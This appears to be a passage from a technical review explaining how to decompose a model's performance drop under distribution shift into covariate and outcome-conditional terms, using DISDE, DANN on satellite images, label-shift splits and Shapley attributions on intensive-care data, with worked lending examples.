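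| Shared mix with the target's error rates | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.245 |
| Target | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.300 |

The source-to-shared term is 0.023, the outcome term is 0.082 and the shared-to-target term is 0.055, and together they account for the whole rise of 0.16. The outcome term was 0.10 when the comparison used the target's mix. It is smaller here because the shared mix has fewer self-employed borrowers, whose error rate rose most.

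Now suppose the new region also has pensioners, who were absent from the old region and default half the time. The target is 40% salaried, 40% self-employed and 20% pensioners, and the other error rates are as before, so its overall error is 0.34. The shared distribution gives pensioners no weight and is two thirds salaried and one third self-employed. The terms become 0.027, 0.083 and 0.090. DISDE counts the pensioners in the shared-to-target term, which requires only their error rate in the new region.

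Cai and colleagues match the usual remedies to the three terms. Reweighting suits a large source-to-shared term, which arises when the target has more of the source's hard cases. New labels or covariates suit a large outcome term. A large shared-to-target term points to cases that were rare or missing in training and on which the model does badly, and the remedy is to collect more of them.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two covariate terms can be somewhat arbitrary, and they advise treating the terms as qualitatively similar. The shared-to-target term uses the target's conditional risk, so part of it may exist only because outcomes have changed. With the source's error rates, the lender's move from the shared mix to the target's would have added 0.037 to the error instead of 0.055. The ambiguity is greater for the pensioners, since nobody can say whether they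 would have behaved differently in the old region. DISDE counts their errors as covariate shift by convention.

### The algorithm

To estimate the averages over S, the analyst reweights real cases. A source case needs a weight proportional to s(x)/p(x), which is q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), and a target case needs p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). These weights have a simple meaning. Mix equal numbers of source and target cases, pick one with covariates x, and q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) is the probability that it came from the target. Each case's weight is thus the probability that it belongs to the other population, and a domain classifier, a model trained to tell source cases from target cases by X, can estimate it. The procedure of Cai and colleagues runs as follows:

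1. Average the model's loss on source cases it was not trained on, and on the target cases. The difference is the drop to explain.
2. Label source cases 0 and target cases 1, pool them, and train a classifier to predict the label from X. Call its probability that a case comes from the target π(x), and the target's share of the pooled cases α.
3. Give each source case the weight π(x)/[(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x))] and each target case the weight (1 − π(x))/[(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x))].
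4. Take the weighted average of the losses in each sample, dividing by the sum of that sample's weights. The results estimate E_S[R₀(X)] and E_S[R₁(X)].
5. Subtract neighbouring quantities in the sequence E₀[R₀(X)], E_S[R₀(X)], E_S[R₁(X)], E₁[R₁(X)].

With 1,000 borrowers from each region, 500 of the 1,300 salaried borrowers and 500 of the 700 self-employed ones come from the target, so π is 0.385 for salaried and 0.714 for self-employed borrowers. The source contains 80 errors among its 800 salaried borrowers and 60 among its 200 self-employed ones. Weighting each source borrower by π gives an error rate of (80 × 0.385 + 60 × 0.714)/(800 × 0.385 + 200 × 0.714) = 0.163, as in the table.

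The denominators in step 3 correct for unequal sample sizes. If the lender has 4,000 source records and 1,000 target records, the classifier will correctly estimate that most borrowers of either kind come from the source, and π falls to 0.135 and 0.385. The correction removes this effect and gives the same three terms as before. Without it, both samples would still end up with the same mix, so the comparison would remain fair, but that mix would be closer to the target's. The terms would be 0.043, 0.092 and 0.025, and they would depend on how many records the lender collected from each.

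Before the correction, every weight lies between 0 and 1, which is an advantage over weighting by q(x)/p(x). Suppose pensioners made up one in a thousand of the source and one in ten of the target. The ratio would give every pensioner in the source a weight of 100, and a few of them would dominate the result. The weight for the shared distribution is just under 1. There is a gain even in the mild case of the lender's two groups. By a standard approximation, 1,000 source borrowers are as informative as about 920 unweighted ones when weighted to the shared distribution, and about 640 when weighted to the target's mix.

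Both the domain classifier and the model under study look better on the cases used to fit them. Cai and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting, dividing the data into parts and computing the weights in each part with a classifier trained on the others. The weights are computed from the classifier's probabilities, so it has to estimate these accurately as well as rank cases correctly. Cai and colleagues train it with the logistic loss, which the true probabilities minimise. They recommend checking that its average probability is close to the target's actual share of the pooled data, along with the usual tests of balance, overlap and calibration. If the classifier separates the populations correctly and with high confidence, there may be little overlap on which to compare them.

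The choice of covariates alone can cause this. If the analyst includes the state's name as a covariate, the classifier will separate the two samples perfectly and the overlap will vanish. A very flexible classifier can cause a similar problem by finding chance patterns that separate the samples.

DISDE handles two populations at a time and works only for measures that are averages over cases, such as accuracy. It does not directly apply to the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall, or to the loss in the worst-off subgroup.

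### Other choices of shared distribution

The weights come from causal inference, where the two groups are usually treated and untreated patients. The counterpart of π(x) there is the propensity score, the probability that a patient with covariates x gets the treatment. In *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016) proposed weighting each patient by the probability of belonging to the opposite group, and called these overlap weights. They compared this method with two older ones: discarding patients whose scores are too close to 0 or 1, and weighting patients to imitate matching them in pairs.

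Cai and colleagues give two alternatives for the shared distribution, which correspond to matching and to discarding extreme scores. The first has density proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x). The second has density proportional to p(x) + q(x) wherever the smaller density is at least a fraction ε of the larger, and zero elsewhere. The table applies both to the lender and includes the source and target mixes for comparison.

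| Mix used for the outcome term | Share of B | Source-to-shared term | Outcome term | Shared-to-target term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source's mix | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| Smaller of p and q | 0.286 | 0.017 | 0.079 | 0.064 |
| pq/(p + q) | 0.317 | 0.023 | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| p + q, with ε = 0.1 | 0.350 | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.045 |
| Target's mix | 0.500 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| p + q, with ε = 0.5 | 0.000 | −0.040 | 0.050 | 0.150 |

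With ε = 0.1, the sum p + q keeps both groups and gives the same result as Kitagawa's formula, 0.085 for the rates and 0.075 for the mix, because her averages also weight each group by its mean share. But her formula has no cutoff, so it would need a source default rate for the pensioners.

In the last row the threshold is 0.5. Self-employed borrowers make up 0.2 of the source and 0.5 of the target, a ratio of 0.4, so the whole group drops out and the outcome term falls to 0.05. In real data, a small change in the threshold can also add or remove many people. Li and colleagues mention an example in which discarding patients with scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 removed 90% of the sample.

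Cai and colleagues repeated their census experiments with the alternatives, trying thresholds from 0.0125 to 0.1, and found the decompositions "generally not too sensitive" to the choice as long as the threshold was reasonable. They still advise against the version with a threshold because someone has to choose the threshold. The lender's figures are consistent with this finding. The definitions that keep both groups differ by less than 0.01 in the outcome term, much less than the 0.03 difference between the source's mix and the target's. This is only partly reassuring, because the three definitions are similar by design and all average over people who are common in both states. An analyst who cares about the effect of changed outcomes on Maryland's actual population needs a different number.

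In an appendix they also look for the shared distribution that gives the outcome term the smallest worst-case variance, and arrive at pq/(α³q + (1 − α)³p). They do not recommend it either, because in one experiment it failed to reflect a covariate shift they had built in. The cubes look like a mistake. The derivation multiplies the variance from each sample by that sample's share of the data, but an average becomes less variable as its sample grows, so the variance should be divided by the share. Redoing the algebra that way gives pq/(αq + (1 − α)p). This is the overlap population of Li and colleagues, who prove that it minimises the variance when outcomes are equally variable in both groups. It is also what the lender gets by skipping the correction for unequal samples. The correction therefore gives up some precision so that the answer does not depend on the sample sizes.

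Li and colleagues regard the overlap population as interesting in itself because it consists of patients to whom doctors currently give either treatment, and a comparison of treatments is most useful for those patients. This is harder to argue for a predictive model, which has to be run on everyone in Maryland. For such a model, the shared distribution is only a way to compare similar people in the two states.

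### The census experiments

Cai and colleagues withheld education from the model so that the drop between West Virginia and Maryland would have a known cause. People in Maryland tend to have more education than those in West Virginia, and education affects employment, so it plays the same role here as the age of the business did for the lender.

The data are 2018 census records. Both the employment model and the domain classifier are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The trees in the employment model are only two levels deep. Cai and colleagues trained this model on 80% of the source records and ran the decomposition on the other 20% and all the target records.

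They also built two covariate shifts by selecting on age. They expected employment to be easy to predict for people up to 25, most of whom are still in school, and harder for older people. In one, the training data contain nobody over 25, as if someone had recruited only near a college campus. In the other, the training data include all ages but over-represent people up to 25. The target in both is the general population.

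The table gives the points of accuracy lost through each term, with standard errors in brackets.

| Source and target | Source-to-shared term | Outcome term | Shared-to-target term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Virginia to Maryland, education withheld | 0.78 (0.71) | 6.29 (1.17) | 1.35 (0.75) |
| Only people up to 25, to the general population | 0.23 (0.43) | −0.01 (0.53) | 17.21 (0.34) |
| People up to 25 over-sampled, to the general population | 2.03 (0.67) | 0.27 (1.05) | 5.15 (0.63) |

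The outcome term accounts for 6.29 of the 8.42 points lost between the states, or about three quarters. Neither covariate term is more than two standard errors from zero. An analyst who did not know how the shift arose would be right to suspect an unrecorded variable, but the decomposition does not identify that variable as education. When Cai and colleagues put education back and refitted the model on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. Adding a missing column to existing records is often cheaper than conducting a new survey.

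Education helps to predict employment in any state, and Cai and colleagues count better overall accuracy as a further benefit of adding it. Some of the nine-point rise may therefore come from a better model and not from removing a shift, so the gap may have closed by less than nine points.

With nobody over 25 in the training data, almost all of the 17.4-point loss falls in the shared-to-target term, and the outcome term is zero to within its error. Both results are correct, because the experiment changed only who was in the sample. To find out what had changed, Cai and colleagues checked which covariate the domain classifier relied on most and found that it was age. This check shows how the populations differ, and such a difference doesn't always lower the model's accuracy, though here it does. The repair described in the first section, training a new model on samples from all ages, fits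 this diagnosis.

Over-sampling the young produces a milder shift, and the source-to-shared term grows from 0.23 to 2.03. Cai and colleagues take this growth as a sign that the training data already contain the people who matter and that reweighting may be enough, and reweighting did repair the model. But the shared-to-target term is still the larger of the two covariate terms, at 5.15 points, so an analyst who followed the suggested remedy for the larger term would have paid for a survey of older people. The domain classifier gives more direct evidence than the sizes of the terms that the training data include older people, because if the source had contained no one over 25, the classifier would have identified people over 25 as target cases with near certainty.

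Reweighting a skewed sample gave an accuracy of 80%, while fresh data from all ages gave 73% on the same kind of population. This is odd, because one would expect the fresh sample to do at least as well unless it was much smaller. The two figures probably don't show which repair is better in general. Cai and colleagues also evaluated each repaired model on the same records that had suggested the repair. They expect this to have a negligible effect on the accuracy figures in most reasonable uses, and with a single round of changes they are probably right.

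The experiments are good tests of the method because the right answer is known, and DISDE finds it each time. They don't measure how common each kind of shift is, because Cai and colleagues chose which variable to withhold and which ages to over-sample. The drop in each experiment also has a single dominant cause. When both kinds of shift are large and the overlap is thin, there is usually no known answer to check the decomposition against, and the conventions about the shared distribution matter more.

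### Hard cases as against a bad model

All three terms measure loss, so they can't separate cases that nobody could predict from cases that this model predicts badly. Cai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model trained on people of all ages. They compare its accuracy on a source group aged 25 or under with its accuracy on a target group aged 18 or over. The two groups overlap at ages 18 to 25.

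Accuracy falls from the source to the shared distribution, then rises from the shared distribution to the target. Employment is easy to predict for children because they generally don't have jobs, but harder for people between 18 and 25, who may or may not still be in school. On its own, the decomposition seems to show that the model performs poorly on young adults.

They then trained a comparison model with deeper trees on each population and measured regret, which is how much less accurate the original model is than the comparison model for the same population. Regret rises from the source to the shared distribution, and rises again from the shared distribution to the target, even though accuracy improves in that second step. So a better model could avoid some of the errors on young adults, but the original model also falls further behind what is achievable on older adults, which accuracy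 alone doesn't show.

By contrast, the lender's model has zero regret in both regions, and measuring this would have shown the lender that refitting was pointless. Measuring regret requires training a good comparison model on the target, and the analyst in Maryland does not have enough labels for that.

### Confidence intervals and the conditions they need

The estimates depend on the domain classifier, which the analyst has to learn from data and which will be somewhat wrong. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimated terms are still approximately normal and their errors halve with four times as much data. This holds even if the classifier's error shrinks as slowly as n to the power −1/4, a rate at which halving it takes sixteen times as much data. They also argue, less formally, that no estimator can have a smaller variance in large samples without extra assumptions.

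The theorem concerns a particular classifier, kernel smoothing, which estimates π(x) by the share of target cases among the neighbours of x. Its conditions are of several kinds:

- The neighbourhoods must be narrower than would be best for the classifier on its own. This undersmoothing makes each probability noisier but less biased, and the noise averages out over many cases.
- The covariates must lie in a bounded region where the pooled data are nowhere too sparse, and their density must be smooth.
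- π(x) must stay away from 0 and 1 by some fixed margin, which is a strict form of overlap.
- The loss must not have very heavy tails, and the conditional risks must be bounded and continuous almost everywhere.

The census experiments do not literally meet these conditions. They use random forests, and many of the covariates are yes-or-no answers, which have no smooth density. Cai and colleagues point out that similar theorems exist for other classifiers under other assumptions. Relying on such theorems without literally meeting their conditions is the usual practice in the field. They also admit that there is no well-known, reliable way to choose the amount of undersmoothing automatically, so an analyst who undersmooths mildly, as advised, cannot confirm that it was enough.

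The experiment with nobody over 25 in the source breaks the overlap condition, since π is 1 for everyone over 25. This probably matters less than it sounds, because the shared distribution gives these people a weight of zero, whereas inverse-probability weights would be infinite. The denominators in the algorithm also never reach zero as long as both samples have a reasonable size.

The standard errors in the table come from the half-sample bootstrap, which repeatedly draws half the data without replacement, reruns the decomposition on each half, and uses the spread of the results. Cai and colleagues prove that this method is valid under the conditions of their theorem. For routine use they recommend the ordinary bootstrap, which draws full-size samples with replacement, although they only conjecture that it is valid. Its standard errors were within about 0.2 points of the half-sample ones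 in every row, and those from a variance formula were also close. For Maryland, the three methods gave standard errors between 0.97 and 1.17 points for the outcome term.

With the largest of these, a rough 95% interval for the outcome term runs from 4 to 8.6 points, out of a total drop of 8.4. The conclusion that outcomes given X changed unfavourably is secure, but the share of the drop due to that change is much less certain, and could easily be a half rather than three quarters. The plots that accompany the paper draw intervals of one standard error on each side, which cover the truth only about two thirds of the time. Doubling their width gives roughly 95% intervals.

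## Satellite image classification: splitting the drop on learned features or on labels

The census experiments split the drop on X, all the inputs the model receives. Cai and colleagues point out that the method works equally well with any variable Z the analyst can compute from a case. This matters for images, because hardly any two photographs share the same pixels. A domain classifier could also separate old images from new ones by slight differences in colour or sharpness, leaving no overlap on which to compare them.

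With conditional risks and a shared distribution defined for Z instead of X, the three-term split of the drop becomes

E₁[R₁(Z)] − E₀[R₀(Z)] = (E_S[R₀(Z)] − E₀[R₀(Z)]) + E_S[R₁(Z) − R₀(Z)] + (E₁[R₁(Z)] − E_S[R₁(Z)])

The algorithm is the same as in the previous section, except that the domain classifier is trained on Z instead of X. The left-hand side, the total drop, is the same for every Z because averaging the conditional risk over Z's distribution gives the overall loss. The choice of Z changes only how the terms divide the drop and what they mean.

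| Z | First and last terms | Middle term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All inputs X | Change in the mix of inputs | Change in Y given X |
| A subset of the inputs | Change in the mix of those inputs | Change in Y and the other inputs, given the subset |
| A network's internal features φ(X) | Change in the mix of features | Change in Y given the features |
| Metadata, such as region | Change in the mix of regions | Change in X and Y within a region |
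| The label Y | Change in the mix of labels | Change in X given Y |

The middle term includes any shift that Z doesn't capture. If Z is the region an image comes from, a large middle term means the model got worse within regions. New buildings there might look different, or buildings that look the same might now have different uses. A split on X would count the first as covariate shift and the second as outcome-conditional shift, but a split on region can't separate them. The values of Z must also overlap between the two distributions, so the year of an image would be as useless here as the state's name was in the census data.

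### Ordinary training and DANN on FMoW-WILDS

For images, Cai and colleagues use FMoW-WILDS, where the task is to classify the type of building or land use in a satellite image. The source images are from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 onwards, and the share of images from each part of the world also differs. FMoW-WILDS belongs to WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added unlabelled images to FMoW-WILDS and tested whether various training methods could use them.

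One of these methods, DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), trains one network to compute features φ(X) that predict the label on source images, and a second to predict from those features whether an image comes from the source or the target. It penalizes the first network when the second succeeds, which pushes the two feature distributions together. Training needs labels only from the source. The aim is for a classifier that works on the source features to also work on the target.

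Cai and colleagues took three networks trained with DANN and three trained on source labels alone. Within each method, the networks differed only in their random seeds. They used the output of each network's second-to-last layer as Z and a logistic regression as the domain classifier. Since a network's prediction depends on the image only through these features, the middle term measures how the label given the features has changed. The table gives points of accuracy lost, averaged over each method's three networks, with rough 95% intervals calculated from the paper's bootstrap standard errors.

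| Term | Ordinary training | DANN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source-to-shared, features | 2.82 (2.5 to 3.1) | 0.25 (0.0 to 0.5) |
| Y given features | −0.04 (−0.8 to 0.7) | 5.29 (4.5 to 6.1) |
| Shared-to-target, features | 4.62 (4.3 to 4.9) | 1.49 (1.2 to 1.7) |
| Whole drop | 7.40 | 7.03 |

With ordinary training, the whole drop comes from the change in the mix of features. DANN cuts the two feature terms from 7.44 points to 1.74, but the part of the drop attributed to Y given the features grows by about as much, and accuracy on the target is no better.

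This pattern arises partly because the terms always add up to the drop. If a method makes the feature distributions indistinguishable, any remaining drop must appear in the middle term. The small feature terms therefore confirm only that DANN aligned the features as intended. It is more informative that the drop itself barely changed. The exact figures also depend on the domain classifier. A more flexible one than logistic regression might find remaining differences in DANN's features, which would move some of the 5.29 points back to the feature terms. The intervals presumably reflect the choice of test images more than variation between training runs, since there are only three networks of each kind.

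Sagawa and colleagues also find that DANN doesn't help, using a stricter measure, accuracy in the region where the network does worst. On the later images, this accuracy was 34.8% with ordinary training and 34.6% with DANN. On images from the source years, it was 60.6% with ordinary training and 57.9% with DANN. Cai and colleagues' claim that no such intervention gives meaningful gains on this dataset is a little too strong, because Noisy Student, which trains a network on another network's guesses at the missing labels, reached 37.8% on the later images. That is still far below the 58.7% reached by a network trained with the true labels of the extra images.

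Both kinds of network used the same images and labels, so the relation between image and land use cannot have changed more for DANN than for ordinary training. The outcome-conditional shift in the DANN column arises from the features. Two images with visibly different contents can have the same features, and the detail the network discards then acts like an omitted variable.

### Why matching the features can change what they predict

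Suppose 20% of the source images and 50% of the target images show industrial sites, and a network trained in the ordinary way has a single feature, "industrial" or "other", which is always right. The mix of features changes between the two periods, but the network makes no errors in either, so its performance does not drop.

Now suppose the feature must have the same distribution in both periods. If the network still gets every source image right, it labels 20% of the images industrial in each period. At least 30% of the target images are then industrial sites with the feature "other". The probability that an image with this feature shows an industrial site is zero in the source and 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 in the target. Matching the feature distributions has therefore created both the outcome-conditional shift and the drop, an increase in the error rate from zero to 0.30 that falls entirely in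 the middle term.

If the features have the same distribution in both periods, any classifier that receives only the features predicts "industrial" equally often in both. Its error rate in each period is at least the distance between that predicted share and the true share. The true shares are 0.50 and 0.20, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.30, however the network computes its features.

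Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound of this kind that also covers partly matched features:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the distance between the two label distributions and d_Z the distance between the two feature distributions. Both are measured by the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound holds when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. In the example it gives a minimum combined error of only about 0.04, compared with 0.30 from the direct argument, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. They also trained DANN to transfer between three sets of handwritten or photographed digits with different label proportions. Accuracy on the target rose quickly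 for fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving.

Some methods try to match the features within each class as well as overall. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) shows that they can't do both when label proportions differ. In the example, if the network represents industrial sites the same way in both periods, and does the same for other sites, the overall mix of features has to change when industrial sites become more common.

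The evidence is against label proportions playing a large role in the result on FMoW-WILDS. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) built the *RLSbench* benchmark from 14 datasets, including this one. They describe the original datasets as having little or no shift in label proportions, so they had to create such shifts by resampling the target. Popular adaptation methods often beat training on the source alone with the original proportions, but often did worse under severe label shift. Rebalancing the classes during training and adjusting the final classifier to an estimate of the target's label proportions often recovered 2 to 10 points.

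Matching can also fail when the label proportions are identical. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, source cases lie evenly between −1 and 0 and target cases between 1 and 2. The label is 1 in the upper half of the source range and in the lower half of the target range, so each label makes up half of both populations. Adding 1 to the source values and subtracting 1 from the target values matches the two distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. But every point now has opposite labels in the two populations, so any classifier's error rates on source and target add up to 1. Before the matching, a classifier that predicted 1 between −½ and 1½ would have made no errors. DANN uses no target labels, so its training can't rule out a reversed match. A milder version of this could have happened with the satellite images, although Cai and colleagues don't test for it.

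In the reversed example the features still determine the label, so a few target labels would be enough to refit the classifier on top of them. But in the industrial example the matched feature no longer distinguishes some industrial sites from everything else, and refitting the last layer can't restore that distinction. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) reports an experiment closer to the first case, in which refitting only the prediction function on target labels, with DANN's features fixed, did almost as well as training a model entirely on target data.

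### Splitting on the label

A shift that is simple in one factorization, P(X)P(Y | X) or P(Y)P(X | Y), can look complicated in the other. For example, the share of industrial sites might again rise from 20% to 50%, but with a model whose only input is whether an image shows a large flat roof. If 60% of industrial sites and 10% of other sites have one in both periods, P(X | Y) is fixed and only the label proportions change. The most accurate model in the source predicts "industrial" whenever the image shows a flat roof.

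| | Source | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of images with a flat roof | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Industrial share among images with a flat roof | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Industrial share among images without one | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Error rate with a flat roof | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Error rate without one | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Overall error rate | 0.16 | 0.25 |

An analyst who splits on X finds both kinds of shift. Flat roofs have become more common, and images both with and without them are now more likely to show an industrial site. With the target's mix of X and the source's error rates, the overall error would be 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.205. The covariate and outcome terms are then 0.045 each. With the shared distribution from the previous section, the outcome term is 0.086 and the two covariate terms total 0.004, so almost the whole drop looks like an outcome-conditional shift.

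Splitting on the label gives a simpler answer. In both periods, the model misses 40% of industrial sites and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The share of industrial sites rises from 20% to 50%, so the drop is (0.50 − 0.20) × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.09. All of it comes from the change in label proportions, and the middle term is zero. Choosing Z = Y thus turns the method into a test for label shift. A large middle term rules out pure label shift, but a term near zero is only consistent with it, because improvements on some images can offset losses on others. The analyst needs labels from the target but no domain classifier, since counting the labels gives the weights.

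Both splits are arithmetically correct, but they suggest different remedies. After a pure label shift, an analyst can adjust the model's probabilities to the new proportions without relearning how industrial sites look. The split on X would suggest getting new labels or new features. Splitting on labels is natural when the label produces the input, as a factory produces the picture of a factory, but P(X | Y) seldom stays exactly fixed in real shifts. In Garg and colleagues' example of COVID-19, the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatment, patients' ages and the virus itself, so P(X | Y) changed too.

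### Images labelled by people

Researchers expect outcome-conditional shift to be rarer in images than in tables because an annotator labeling the object in a photograph can see everything that determines the label, while the repayment of a loan depends on events that no application form records. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a retitled version of the study by Liu and colleagues, reports that outcome-conditional shifts are the most common kind in its tabular data.

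The satellite results fit this expectation. With ordinary training, the term for Y given the features is −0.04, and its interval excludes anything above about a point. The network trained on the true labels of images from both periods is more direct evidence. Its accuracy in the worst region was 65.4% on the early images and 58.7% on the late ones, against 60.6% and 34.8% for ordinary training. If the same picture had meant different things in the two periods, the later labels would probably have hurt accuracy on the early images, but they helped on both. The network might have recognised the period from the image and applied different rules, but this would have been unnecessary if the rules were the same.

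This is still only one dataset, and its labels don't come from the images alone. Sagawa and colleagues note that labelling land use requires map data as well as expert annotation, so two buildings that look alike from above may have different labels.

The split probably depends on how the label arises, not on whether the input is an image. In another WILDS task, a model predicts the wealth of an area from satellite images, with labels from household surveys. Two villages can look the same from above and differ in wealth, and the relation between roofs and income may well vary from country to country. With ordinary training, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth fell from 0.66 in the source countries to 0.49 in new ones, measured in urban or rural areas, whichever was worse. Splitting that drop would test the explanation better than FMoW-WILDS does, because the two tasks use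 the same kind of images and differ only in where the labels come from.

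## Clinical prediction across hospitals: how the order and the causal graph change the split

In the satellite example, the two ways of factoring the joint distribution led to different explanations of the same drop. After choosing one, the analyst still has to decide which factor to change first. The lender's error rate rose by 0.16, and the part of that rise due to outcome-conditional shift depends on the mix of borrowers used to compare the two regions' default rates.

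| Mix used for the comparison | Outcome term | Share of the drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target's mix (X changes first) | 0.100 | 62.5% |
| Average of the two orders | 0.085 | 53% |
| Shared distribution | 0.082 | 51% |
| Source's mix (Y given X changes first) | 0.070 | 44% |

From the same records, an analyst who changes X first can correctly calculate that the drop is mostly outcome-conditional shift, while one who changes Y given X first can correctly calculate that it is mostly covariate shift. The shared distribution of Cai and colleagues gives nearly an even split. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) also uses their shared distribution to compare consumers simulated by a language model with real ones.

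The two orders differ by the interaction, which in the notation of Kitagawa's formula is

Σ(p₁ − p₀)(r₁ − r₀) = −0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.03

The interaction is zero if the error rate rises by the same amount in every group, because the changes in the groups' shares add up to zero. It is large when the model gets much worse on the cases that become more common. This could happen in a hospital if the arrival of sicker patients also changes how doctors treat them.

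Depending on the order, the decomposition estimates what would happen to the new region's borrowers at the old default rates or to the old region's borrowers at the new ones. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) makes both comparisons for a single case whose output has changed and averages the results.

### Averaging over every order

Two pieces of a joint distribution can change in two orders, but six can change in 720. The usual way to average over these orders comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings when each member's contribution depends on who has already joined. Each member receives the average of what they add over all possible orders of joining. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) applied this method to distribution shift in *Why did the distribution change?*, treating the pieces of the joint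 distribution as the members.

For a performance drop, let v(T) be the change in average loss when only the pieces in the set T take their target form and the rest stay as they were in the source. With n pieces in total, the Shapley value of piece j is

φⱼ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × (v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T))

where the sum runs over all sets T that do not contain j. For two pieces this is Kitagawa's average. Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy four axioms:

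- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole drop.
- Null player: a piece that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
- Symmetry: two pieces that make the same difference to every set get the same amount.
- Additivity: if the loss is a sum of two costs, such as missed defaults and refused good borrowers, the attributions for the two costs add up to the attributions for the total.

These axioms remove the dependence on order, but the split still depends on the choice of pieces. In the flat-roof example, with P(X) and P(Y | X) as the pieces, changing P(X) first gives 0.045 to each. Changing P(Y | X) first gives −0.025 to P(X) and 0.115 to P(Y | X). The Shapley values average the two orders, giving 0.010 to P(X) and 0.080 to P(Y | X). With P(Y) and P(X | Y) as the pieces, P(Y) gets the whole 0.090 and P(X | Y) gets nothing.

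Both attributions satisfy all four axioms and use the same two samples. Any joint distribution of two variables factors both ways, so more data from the two periods would not rule out either attribution. To say that a change in land use caused the drop, an analyst has to know from outside the data that land use determines what the image looks like.

### A causal graph as the source of the list

Zhang and colleagues take the list from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph gives one piece per variable, the distribution of that variable given its causal parents:

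P(all variables) = Π P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

Considering only each variable's distribution given its parents in the causal graph keeps the list short. Without a graph, the number of possible marginal and conditional distributions grows exponentially with the number of variables. (Singh and colleagues examine subsets of the covariates without a graph.) Using the graph also keeps the explanation of the shift short. If only the age of patients changes, the distributions of all variables that depend on age change too, but their distributions given their parents do not. Using marginal distributions instead would attribute the shift to all of these variables.

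The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the graph and list the pieces.
2. For each piece, estimate a weight for every source case, equal to the piece's target probability divided by its source probability.
3. For each set of pieces, multiply the weights of its members and take the weighted average of the source losses. The rise over the unweighted average is v for that set.
4. Combine the values of v with Shapley's formula.

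For the lender, changing only P(Y | X) gives more weight to source borrowers who defaulted. Both groups' default rates rose by half, so every defaulter gets a weight of 1.5. Among borrowers who repaid, salaried ones get 0.94 and self-employed ones get 0.79. The weighted error rate is 0.21, 0.07 above the source's.

Such a weight can be computed by dividing the odds from a domain classifier trained on the variable and its parents by the odds from one trained on only the parents. With equal-sized samples, the odds that a salaried defaulter comes from the target are 0.94 and the odds for any salaried borrower are 0.625, so the weight is 1.5.

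Zhang and colleagues assume that the graph is correct, that every variable in it is recorded, and that the shift arises from separate changes in some of the pieces. They also require everything that occurs in the target to occur in the source. Their method has no equivalent of the shared distribution, so a lender with pensioners in the target but none in the source would have to remove them before using it.

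Swapping source and target also reverses the sign of each attribution without changing its size, which is not true with a fixed order. For example, if the lender treats the new region as the source and again changes X first, the covariate term is −0.09, not the −0.06 that reversing the sign alone would give.

### Intensive-care patients in the Midwest and the South

Zhang and colleagues' main case study uses the eICU Collaborative Research Database, which holds 200,859 anonymised intensive-care records from 208 American hospitals. They trained a model on the four Midwestern hospitals with the most records and applied it to the four largest in the South. The model, an ensemble of decision trees, uses 20 features, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, to predict whether a patient will die.

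Earlier work had found only small performance drops between regions in this setting, so they added a further shift. They kept 67% of the Midwestern training records, making patients under 63, the median age, five times as likely to be selected as the rest. The South therefore had a much larger share of older patients than the training data. Their causal graph, based on an earlier study that used causal discovery algorithms, has six nodes: age, demographics, elective surgery, vital signs, laboratory results and death. The method therefore divides the drop among six pieces, one for each node, and has 64 sets of pieces to evaluate.

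They measured performance with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The score rose by 0.0366 from the Midwest to the South. The age distribution accounted for 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, and the other five pieces together accounted for the remaining 0.0258.

Zhang and colleagues then added more older Midwestern patients to the training data and refitted the model. Performance in the South improved by 10.8%, and the performance drop shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on records from both regions or on the few southern records alone. Age was no longer a significant factor afterwards, and they suggest next addressing vital signs given age and demographics, which contributed more.

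The planted shift provides a partial check on the attribution. The repair removed about 0.0134 of the drop (36.6% of 0.0366), which is not far from the 0.0108 attributed to age. The first figure compares two models and the second concerns only one, so they need not match exactly, but a large mismatch would have been worrying. The correct attribution for the other 70% of the drop is unknown.

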